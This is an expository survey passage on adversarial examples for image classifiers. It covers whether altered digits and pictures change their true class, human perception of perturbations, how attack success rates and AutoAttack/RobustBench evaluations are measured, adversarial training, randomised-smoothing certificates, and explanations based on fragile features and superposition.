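| Change to the digit | Digits | Undefended network | Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| few pixels | 55 | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| up to 0.3 per pixel | 21 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
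| up to 0.4 per pixel | 37 | 51% | 16% | 8% |

All three classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. The digit counts are small, so the undefended network's 33% amounts to seven digits.

Even a mathematical proof of robustness does not prevent this error. One classifier was proven to keep the correct test label for at least 87% of MNIST digits under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On 100 digits altered automatically within that limit, it gave the original test label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues don't dispute the proof, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, which is wrong once the digit has changed.

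### Does robustness to flips cause missed changes?

If the budget is large enough to include a picture of another class, a classifier cannot both keep its label throughout the budget and label every picture correctly. For example, if a picture of another class lies at distance 0.3 from the original, a classifier that keeps its label everywhere within 0.4 must mislabel that picture. If the nearest picture of another class lies outside the budget, a classifier can in principle do both.

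Training a network to resist input changes seems to cause errors even when the budget is small. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and as the budget grew, the networks' labels for the altered digits matched people's labels less often. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 missed more changes of 0.3 and above than an undefended network did. Networks trained with budgets below 0.1 were also more vulnerable.

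The earlier experiment gives weaker support. The undefended network that Jacobsen and colleagues tested agreed with people on 54% of the few-pixel changes and none of the ℓ∞ changes. Two of the defended classifiers did slightly better on the few-pixel changes, at 56% and 58%. The defended classifiers' apparent disadvantage therefore depends on which undefended network is used for comparison.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended network. All these measurements come from MNIST, where classifiers can withstand much larger changes than on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict to appear on photographs once networks become robust enough.

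With photographs, adversarially trained networks so far seem better than standard ones at ignoring the right changes. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) started from photographs in 12 ImageNet classes and searched for large changes that left a network's response the same. People recognised the resulting pictures better when the search used an adversarially trained network than when it used a standard one. The search wasn't trying to change the true class, so this doesn't refute the MNIST results, but it shows that robustness doesn't make every kind of insensitivity worse.

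### Text edits that should change the label

A contrast set tests for missed changes in text. An editor changes a test example just enough to change its correct label, then checks whether the classifier's label changes too. Tramèr and colleagues compare their digits to the documents in Kaushik and colleagues (2019), who asked people to change a document's meaning with as few edits as possible. These are called counterfactual edits because they show how the text would have had to differ for another label to be correct. The edited texts can also be used as extra training data.

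In the invented film review, replacing "delightful" with "dreadful" broke the rules of the synonym search, but it is the right edit for a contrast set because it changes the correct label. A classifier that still outputs "positive" after the edit is wrong.

Suppose each edit to a review changes its correct label, and a classifier labels 100 original reviews correctly but gives each edited version the same label as its original. The classifier gets half of the 200 texts right, but it scores zero if a pair counts only when both labels are right. To check that the edits are valid, readers must confirm that the correct label has changed, whereas Morris and colleagues asked readers whether an edit had preserved the meaning.

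### Whether the same changes affect people

If people make the same mistakes as a classifier, their labels are a less reliable check. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people, who saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns to cut short further processing. The participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. To make the altered pictures, the researchers changed pixels by up to 32 brightness levels to mislead ten networks at once, each of which first blurred the picture roughly as the eye does.

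People made more mistakes on these pictures than on the originals. To check that the changes had not just made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, and in most cases people did better on those. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what are probably the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbations than with the upside-down ones (95% confidence interval), and the average difference was 0.66 standard deviations.

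Elsayed and colleagues also gave people only wrong answers to choose from. They might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. People chose the class favoured by the perturbation more than half the time, so the changes pushed their answers towards that class. Elsayed and colleagues argue that the true classes had not changed, because people with unlimited time could generally still recognise the pictures.

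In a follow-up by Veerabadran and colleagues, people still made more mistakes on adversarial pictures than on controls when they had no time limit. The 50 participants sorted altered pictures of cats and dogs, and got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the controls wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the perturbations may have hidden useful parts of the pictures.

Three further experiments used smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness levels, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each experiment had 389 to 396 participants, who saw two versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, for example, they might be asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Averaged over the sizes of change, their choices agreed with the perturbation 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance in one experiment and 5 to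 7 points more often in the other two.

With a perturbation budget of 2, people chose the expected omelette, or the equivalent picture in other trials, 52% of the time. A network that was not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. People would also score 52% if the perturbation determined 4% of their answers and they guessed the rest at random. The effect is statistically reliable, but it could arise without anyone seeing a cat. When people labelled single altered pictures, they made few errors even with a budget of 16.

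Researchers also disagree about what forced-choice tests show for fooling inputs. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate a machine's label, even for pictures that looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attribute much of this agreement to educated guesses based on features such as colour, made easier by the small number of answers offered. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance. People can also guess which label a machine would give without seeing the object themselves.

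### Perturbations that draw the new class

Perturbations made with an adversarially trained network change people's answers far more than those made with a standard network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed pictures for 200 milliseconds to people recruited from a pool of 119. Each person chose among nine categories, including dog, bird and crab. The researchers made the perturbations with either a standard network or networks trained to resist such changes, using ℓ2 budgets of up to 30.

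At a budget of 30, the best untargeted search on a robust network led people to choose something other than the original category about 90% of the time. Perturbations from the standard network had very little effect at the same budget. When the search aimed at a chosen category, people picked that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category had almost no effect within the same budget. Results for the untargeted pictures changed little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing probably doesn't explain them.

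These answers indicate a change in what people saw, because the original category was still among the nine choices. Gaziv and colleagues call the changes "low-norm" because two ImageNet pictures typically lie about 130 apart. But replacing the goldfinch with a pineapple required a change of only 19, so a budget of 30 is large enough to change the true class. If the search turns a dog into something people call a bird, the label "bird" may be right.

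Perturbations made against robust networks often contain visible parts of the new class. This is probably because adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to noise-like changes, so a search has to add features that also mean something to people. Other requirements on the perturbation can have a similar effect. Elsayed and colleagues point to a picture of a cat that developed computer-like features when it was altered to get the label "computer" from many viewpoints.

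For such pictures, the property can change gradually. A few feathers on a dog may not make it a bird, and viewers may disagree about a picture halfway between the two. A test that counts every label change within the budget as an error can then penalise correct answers. A fairer test would count only the altered pictures that people still assign to the original class, although the result would depend on how many viewers must agree.

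People and robust networks may sort pictures differently even when the same perturbations affect both. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, with one preferring "lion" and the other "race car", for example. They used an image generator to keep the pictures fairly natural. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

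Each of the four classifiers predicted 48.6% to 51.3% of people's choices on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants predicted 85.0% to 86.8%. The classifiers' scores had to average 50%, because people chose between the two classifiers' labels, so each choice matched exactly one classifier. The result does show that none of the four was consistently closer to people than the others.

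Comparing participants with 17 other robust classifiers avoids this problem, because those classifiers played no part in making the pictures. The classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were made to be difficult for robust classifiers, so the gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

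## How often the search succeeds

Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and a search flips 200 of those 940 labels. The success rate is 200/940, or 21.3%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures whose labels stay correct, which is 740/1,000, or 74.0%. The two figures don't add up to 100% because the 60 pictures that were mislabeled from the start lower the robust accuracy but are left out of the success rate.

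Papers calculate the success rate with different denominators. Shirian and colleagues divide by only the inputs that the classifier first labels correctly, as above. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by all inputs and count every wrong label within the budget as a success. Their formula gives 26.0% in this example because it includes pictures that were already mislabeled, which need no perturbation.

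### What a published rate depends on

Allowing larger input changes, more queries or more restarts can raise the success rate. DPAttack's rate, for example, rose from 55% to 97.5% when the query limit increased from 50 to 1,000. Requiring one chosen label lowers the success rate.

The choice of norm can change the result completely. Scionis and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with different norms. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of these networks against the researchers' strongest combination of searches.

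| Norm used in training | ℓ1, budget 12 | ℓ2, budget 0.5 | ℓ∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% |
| all three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The searches found ℓ1 changes that flip nearly all of the third network's labels, even though it does far better than the others in the ℓ∞ column. The networks also differ in size and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of the training norm.

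### Networks without a defence

Gradient searches with the usual budgets flip practically every label of an ordinary network. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a WideResNet-28-10, a common network design, that labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Its robust accuracy is 0.00% at both an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 drops from 76.52% to 0.00% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

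Rates well below 100% on such networks usually come from a tight budget or a weak search. With the ℓ1 budgets that Shirian and colleagues chose, three uncapped searches flipped 89% to 97% of the labels on their CIFAR networks and 86% to 90% on an ImageNet ResNet-50. On a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, the same three searches flipped 63.5%, 71.1% and 76.0%. At least 76.0% of the transformer's labels can therefore be flipped within the budget, and the weakest search missed many of them.

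### Training on the perturbed pictures

Adversarial training is behind nearly all the best results on RobustBench. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write its objective for CIFAR-10 as follows, where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss:

minimise over θ the average over training examples (x, y) of [highest L(f_θ(x + δ), y) for any δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255].

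The part in brackets is a search for the most damaging perturbation, and the rest is ordinary training on whatever the search finds. In practice the two alternate:

```
for each batch of training pictures:
    search:   run 10 PGD steps of 2/255 against the current network
    update:   adjust the weights to lower the loss on the pictures found
```

For a detector whose score is a weighted sum, the search can find the worst perturbation exactly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, that perturbation lowers the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ by 1.1. Training therefore treats an input with a score of 1 as if it scored −0.1, and keeps adjusting the weights until the input has a larger margin. For a neural network, ten PGD steps only approximate the worst perturbation, so training doesn't guarantee that the network will withstand a better search.

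The ten steps make each training iteration take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues also use a variant of the loss called TRADES, which is the loss on the original picture plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for the original and perturbed pictures. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between ordinary and robust accuracy.

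### The cost in ordinary accuracy

All the results below except the row for Mądry and colleagues come from the tables of Croce and colleagues, whose newest entries date from 2024. That row comes from a 2020 version of the ranking, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
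|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, trained in 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10, trained in 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | best listed, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, no defence | 76.52% | 0.00% |
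| ImageNet | ResNet-50, trained in 2020 | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet | best listed, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Comparing networks of the same design gives the best estimate of how much ordinary accuracy a network loses when it is made robust. On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the loss for a WideResNet-28-10 shrank from 5.1 points in 2019 to 2.3 in 2023, while robust accuracy rose. Much of this improvement came from extra training images, including millions made by image generators. The loss is not fixed, since one entry that combines an ordinary and a robust network reaches 95.19% ordinary and 69.71% robust accuracy, although running two networks takes more computation.

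The search still flips 21.3% of the best CIFAR-10 network's correct labels and 24.1% of the best ImageNet network's. It succeeds more often when small pictures are sorted into more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best listed network has 75.22% ordinary accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy at the same budget of 8/255, so the search flips 43.3% of its correct labels.

Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling natural changes. When Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, an ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, but three adversarially trained networks labelled only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Croce and colleagues also report that adversarial training helps on average across the many kinds of corruption in the same test.

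### How far larger networks and more data could go

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the best CIFAR-10 network in the table, wanted to know whether scale alone would solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. For pictures of ideal quality, they model the loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

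where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that they fit to the results. Enlarging the network shrinks only the term with N, and adding pictures shrinks only the term with D. E would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Lower picture quality raises E and makes each extra picture less useful.

In the main fit, the best way to use ten times as much computation is to make the network about 3.0 times larger and the training set about 3.3 times larger. By this standard, the previous record-holding network was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older one with 267 million. The fit therefore makes useful predictions near the tested sizes.

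The paper also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at around 90%, even with unlimited ideal data. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The paper's best network needed more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the curve by a factor of up to a billion. It also assumes the same network family and training method.

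To find out what might cause the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the research team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network got wrong. If the people also labelled the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy on all 10,000 attacked pictures would be 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 correctly, which would give it 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

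A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong label, because the picture now seemed to show a different animal or vehicle. The rest showed nothing clearly. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

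These pictures are further evidence that a perturbation of 8/255 can change or remove the property, at least when the search runs against a robust network. But the agreement between the two estimates of 90% may be a coincidence. On average, people mislabelled about 950 of the 2,629 attacked pictures, and their accuracy was about 25% higher on the unaltered versions. They must therefore have mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all of their mistakes. The three people also belonged to the research team. The search targeted the network, so the result does not measure how well people would do against perturbations designed to fool them.

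### Low success rates from weak searches

When a search flips few labels, the classifier may be robust, or the search may have missed flips that exist. For many published defences, the search turned out to have missed them. For example, Athalye and colleagues found masked gradients in seven defences, then completely defeated six of them and partially defeated the other.

Later researchers knew of this problem and tried to design searches against their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences whose designers had tried this, and found ways around all of them. RobustBench's ranking from the same year includes four methods, presented as defences in 2019 and 2020, with robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. Their ordinary accuracy was 89% to 94%, so they behaved much like undefended networks.

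Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) proposed MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an already trained robust network to remove small variations of its internal features around their mean. They reported record robust accuracies of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues list lower figures for the best MeanSparse networks, 73.10% and 58.92%. In all four cases where their tables for these datasets also include the same network design without MeanSparse, that version does slightly better.

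The likely reason is a stronger search, since RobustBench is meant to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network. An operation that removes small variations has a derivative of zero where it removes them, which could prevent a gradient search from finding useful directions.

Spiking neural networks, whose units send on-off pulses, have a similar problem. Because a pulse either occurs or doesn't, searches need a smooth approximation of it to calculate a gradient. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) adapts the shape of this approximation during the search and sets step sizes automatically. This raised success rates substantially across several training methods and network designs. According to the paper, earlier work had significantly overestimated the robustness of these networks.

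The search's success also depends on the software used. Cinà and colleagues tested versions of APGD from different software libraries on CIFAR-10. On a scale where 100% means matching the best known result at every budget, one version scored 90.9% and another 26%. They say such gaps often come from small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A researcher who picked the weaker version could mistakenly report that a network is robust without making an obvious error.

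### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced along with APGD, reduces this risk by running four fixed searches with no settings to choose. Two are versions of APGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with the DLR loss. The others are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the gradient-free Square Attack. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail to flip its label.

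A small demonstration by Croce and colleagues shows why running several searches helps. They used 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and the 2019 network with 59.53% robust accuracy on the full test set. After a standard PGD search, 29 of the 50 labels (58.0%) were still correct. In a separate run, the network labelled 46 of the 50 original pictures correctly. APGD with cross-entropy flipped 19 of those labels, and APGD with the DLR loss flipped one of the remaining 27, leaving 26 of the 50 correct (52%). Together, the two APGD searches succeeded on 20 of the 46 pictures, or 43.5%.

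RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank defences, but it restricts which ones can enter. A network must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation loop. These rules correspond to the three causes of masked gradients described by Athalye and colleagues. They make the ranking more reliable, but a good AutoAttack result for a defence that breaks one of them is weak evidence of robustness. The organisers also accept results from searches designed for one defence, since even a permitted network may have a weakness that AutoAttack's four fixed searches miss.

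The robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is only an upper bound on the true value. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports an attack that succeeds more often than AutoAttack on most of the robust networks tested, using on average 1/38 as many forward passes and 1/16 as many backward passes.

### Robustness curves

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, while the distances from a search for the smallest change cover every budget at once. The robustness curve is

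ρ(ε) = share of inputs whose smallest known flip is larger than ε.

An input that is mislabeled from the start has a distance of 0. Suppose the smallest flips for five pictures, in brightness levels, are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12 on network A, and 0, 5, 6, 7 and 7 on network B. At a budget of 4, A has a robust accuracy of 60% and B has 80%. At a budget of 8, A still has 40% and B has 0%. The curves of robust accuracy against budget therefore cross, which a ranking at either budget alone would not show.

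AttackBench (Cinà et al.) uses these curves to compare searches instead of networks. It tests 102 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks and allows each attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes. It keeps the best perturbation found at any point, whereas many libraries return the last one.

For each network, the benchmark takes the smallest flip that any search found for each picture and draws the curve for those distances, called the frontier. A search scores 100% if its own curve matches the frontier. To calculate lower scores, one starts from a rectangle whose height is the ordinary accuracy and whose width is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero:

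optimality = (rectangle − area under the search's curve) / (rectangle − area under the frontier).

If the ordinary accuracy is 0.9 and the frontier reaches zero at 10 brightness levels, the rectangle has an area of 9. If the area under a search's curve is 5 and the area under the frontier is 4, the search scores (9 − 5)/(9 − 4), or 80%. A perfect score means only that no other search in the benchmark found a smaller label-flipping change for any picture. The most effective searches across the two datasets were σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD.

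### Combining searches for the smallest change

In a July 2026 paper, Scionis and colleagues studied combinations of searches on 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures for each. They used 17 of the networks to choose the combinations and kept the other 13 for testing.

The procedure starts with no searches. At each step, it adds queries to the search that will raise the average optimality most per added query. It can also add restarts, or runs aimed at one of the nine most likely wrong labels. For each norm, it produces combinations of searches that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per picture, each extending the one before. For ℓ∞, the smallest combination uses 800 queries for FMN and 3,200 for versions of APGD-min.

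The table shows the number of networks on which the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack. The standard budgets are those commonly used with AutoAttack, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Whole curve, 13 test networks | Standard budget, 13 test networks | Standard budget, all 30 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 20 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 29 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | 13 |

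At the standard ℓ2 budget, the combination lowered the test networks' robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. For ℓ∞, the norm used for most published rates, AutoAttack lowered it by 0.2 points more, or two pictures in 1,000. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, between 192 and 6,691 per picture on the test networks. It uses the fewest on networks that are easy to fool, because it stops searching once a picture's label flips.

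The comparison over whole curves is less favourable to AutoAttack partly because of how the researchers had to make it. AutoAttack gives one point per budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and joined the points with straight lines. Where the true curve is convex, these lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look slightly weaker than it is. The researchers also acknowledge that the new combinations can't fairly test a defence that masks gradients, because they use only gradient searches, whereas AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases.

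The defences' rankings changed considerably with the budget ε. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at different ℓ2 budgets on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. With ℓ∞ budgets on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places. Some change is inevitable, because at a budget of zero the ranking depends only on ordinary accuracy. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of networks whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget, which suggests that most of the ℓ∞ changes occur at smaller budgets.

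Defences can be ranked without choosing a budget by dividing the area under each defence's curve by the area under a curve made from the most robust network for each picture. These rankings hardly changed between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, but they depend on the norm. The network with 66.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 ranks first of 20 for ℓ∞ and 16th for ℓ2. A single number also doesn't show whether a network does well at small budgets or large ones, which may matter more to someone choosing a classifier for a particular use.

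The curves can also save work. More queries can only lower a curve, so if a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an older defence's curve after 12,000, the new defence cannot match the older one in the same test.

### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

A better search can lower any of these figures, but not a certified bound, which is a proof that no perturbation within a given distance changes the label. Randomised smoothing provides such bounds for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

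The method builds a new classifier from an existing network. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise in each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the network gives the most common label with probability p, where p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

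R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed classifier's label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

The proof is based on the worst network that could produce the observed p. Moving the input by δ moves every noisy copy by δ. The label loses the most probability if the network gives it to all copies on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and the copies move towards the other side. In that case, the label's probability after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. The proof doesn't depend on gradients or the network's design, so masked gradients can't affect it.

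With σ = 0.25, a label that appears on 60% of the noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.06. At 90% the radius is 0.32, and at 99% it is 0.58.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the radius is calculated from a lower limit estimated from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 0.99993 and the radius to 0.95. Certifying one picture can therefore take far more runs of the network than testing it with AutoAttack, and the certificate still has a small chance of being wrong.

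A larger σ allows a larger radius, but the network has to recognise pictures through more noise. Even σ = 0.25 typically changes every entry by 64 brightness levels, so smoothing also lowers ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of test pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the 59.68% on RobustBench, which is for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Changing every entry of a 224 × 224 colour picture by 4/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 size of about 6.1, twelve times the certified radius of 0.5. To stay within that radius, a uniform change to every entry can be at most about a third of a brightness level.

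For a given classifier, norm and budget, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy that remains after the best search. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs with a correct label and a large enough certified radius, so it is a lower bound, apart from sampling error. As with the proof for the MNIST classifier, the certificate shows only that the label won't change, not whether the property is present.

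## Why trained classifiers accept these inputs

A certificate gives a distance within which the label cannot change, but it doesn't explain why ordinary training leaves the decision boundary so close to most inputs. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not why training produces weights that respond so strongly to changes people ignore. Researchers have looked for the reason in the training data, the way networks store information, the information they discard, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

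### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples come from real regularities in the data. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns may be so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is above zero on average. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when a search makes y·f(x) as low as the allowed input changes permit. For example, if a feature equals y for 90% of inputs and −y for the other 10%, the average is 0.8. If the search can lower y·f(x) by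 0.3 on every input, the average falls to 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the search can lower it by 1.5, the average falls to −0.7, so the feature is not robust and indicates the wrong class on average.

An example with two independent, normally distributed inputs shows why training would favour a fragile feature. The first input, x₁, averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second, x₂, averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05.

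| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy after the worst ℓ2 change of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| sign of x₁ | 84.1% | 78.8% |
| sign of x₁ + 40x₂ | 98.7% | 9.0% |

The second classifier is the most accurate one possible, and ordinary training would approach it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for this kind of data, adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to directions like x₂, even though those directions improve its accuracy on unaltered inputs.

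### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real pictures contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only fragile patterns could help:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a new label for each training picture.
3. Find a small perturbation that makes the network give the picture that label.
4. Store the altered picture with the new label.
5. Train a new network on the stored pictures, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

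In one version they chose the new labels at random. In the other they followed a fixed rule, such as replacing every "dog" label with "cat". The table gives the new networks' accuracy on the unaltered test pictures.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered pictures, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

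These results are surprising because every label in the altered training sets looks wrong to a person. With random labels, a picture's visible content is unrelated to its label, so a classifier that relied on that content would get about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right. Under the fixed rule, such a classifier would learn to call dogs cats and get almost none right. A network could reach 43.7% only by using something in the perturbations that also occurs in unaltered pictures of the new class.

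Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set without the fragile patterns. For each original picture, they took an unrelated one and changed it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same output for both. A classifier trained on the changed pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked test pictures. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the classifier trained on them had almost no robustness. The data therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same, although adversarial training still helped select the patterns.

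Goh (2019) objected that the perturbations might have added some robust features of the new class to the pictures. This leakage explains a small part of the accuracy with random labels. It can't explain the result under the fixed rule, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

Goh also noted that a feature can meet the definition of useful and fragile just by combining a robust pattern with a useless fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this, but reply that networks trained on the altered pictures would have failed on the ordinary test if the features were only such combinations.

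Nakkiran (2019) showed that some adversarial examples don't exploit useful patterns. These examples don't transfer to other networks, and training on them doesn't produce a good classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and claim only that fragile patterns are one cause of label flips.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are really useful. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from supervised models, which learn from labelled examples. A pattern that helps one supervised model may help another without helping models that learn from the same pictures in other ways.

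### Three features in two dimensions

Another explanation is that networks have too little space to represent each feature separately. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18, for example, produces 512 numbers, from which the network must calculate scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes. Networks appear to cope by giving each feature a direction in the space of these numbers and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but a search for label-flipping changes can activate features in combinations that natural inputs never produce.

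Suppose a small network receives three inputs and should report which is the largest. It has only two hidden units, so it stores x₁ along the direction (1, 0), x₂ along (0, 1) and x₃ along (0.71, −0.71). The hidden units then hold x₁ + 0.71x₃ and x₂ − 0.71x₃. To score a class, the network measures how far this point lies along the class's direction:

score 1 = x₁ + 0.71x₃

score 2 = x₂ − 0.71x₃

score 3 = x₃ + 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂

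For the input (0.5, 0.6, 0), the scores are 0.5, 0.6 and −0.07, so the label is correctly 2. Raising x₃ to 0.1 changes the scores to 0.57, 0.53 and 0.03. The label becomes 1, although x₂ is still the largest input. With three hidden units, the directions could be at right angles to each other, in which case raising x₃ would change only score 3.

The arrangement of the directions matters too. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with one that stores x₃ along (0.71, 0.71). In the second arrangement, raising x₃ adds the same amount to scores 1 and 2, so it doesn't help swap those two labels.

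### Making networks more or less crowded

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they stored more features per dimension, but is cautious about extending this to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) repeated the test with a stronger search for adversarial examples. They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. The networks stored more features when each feature was rarer in the data.

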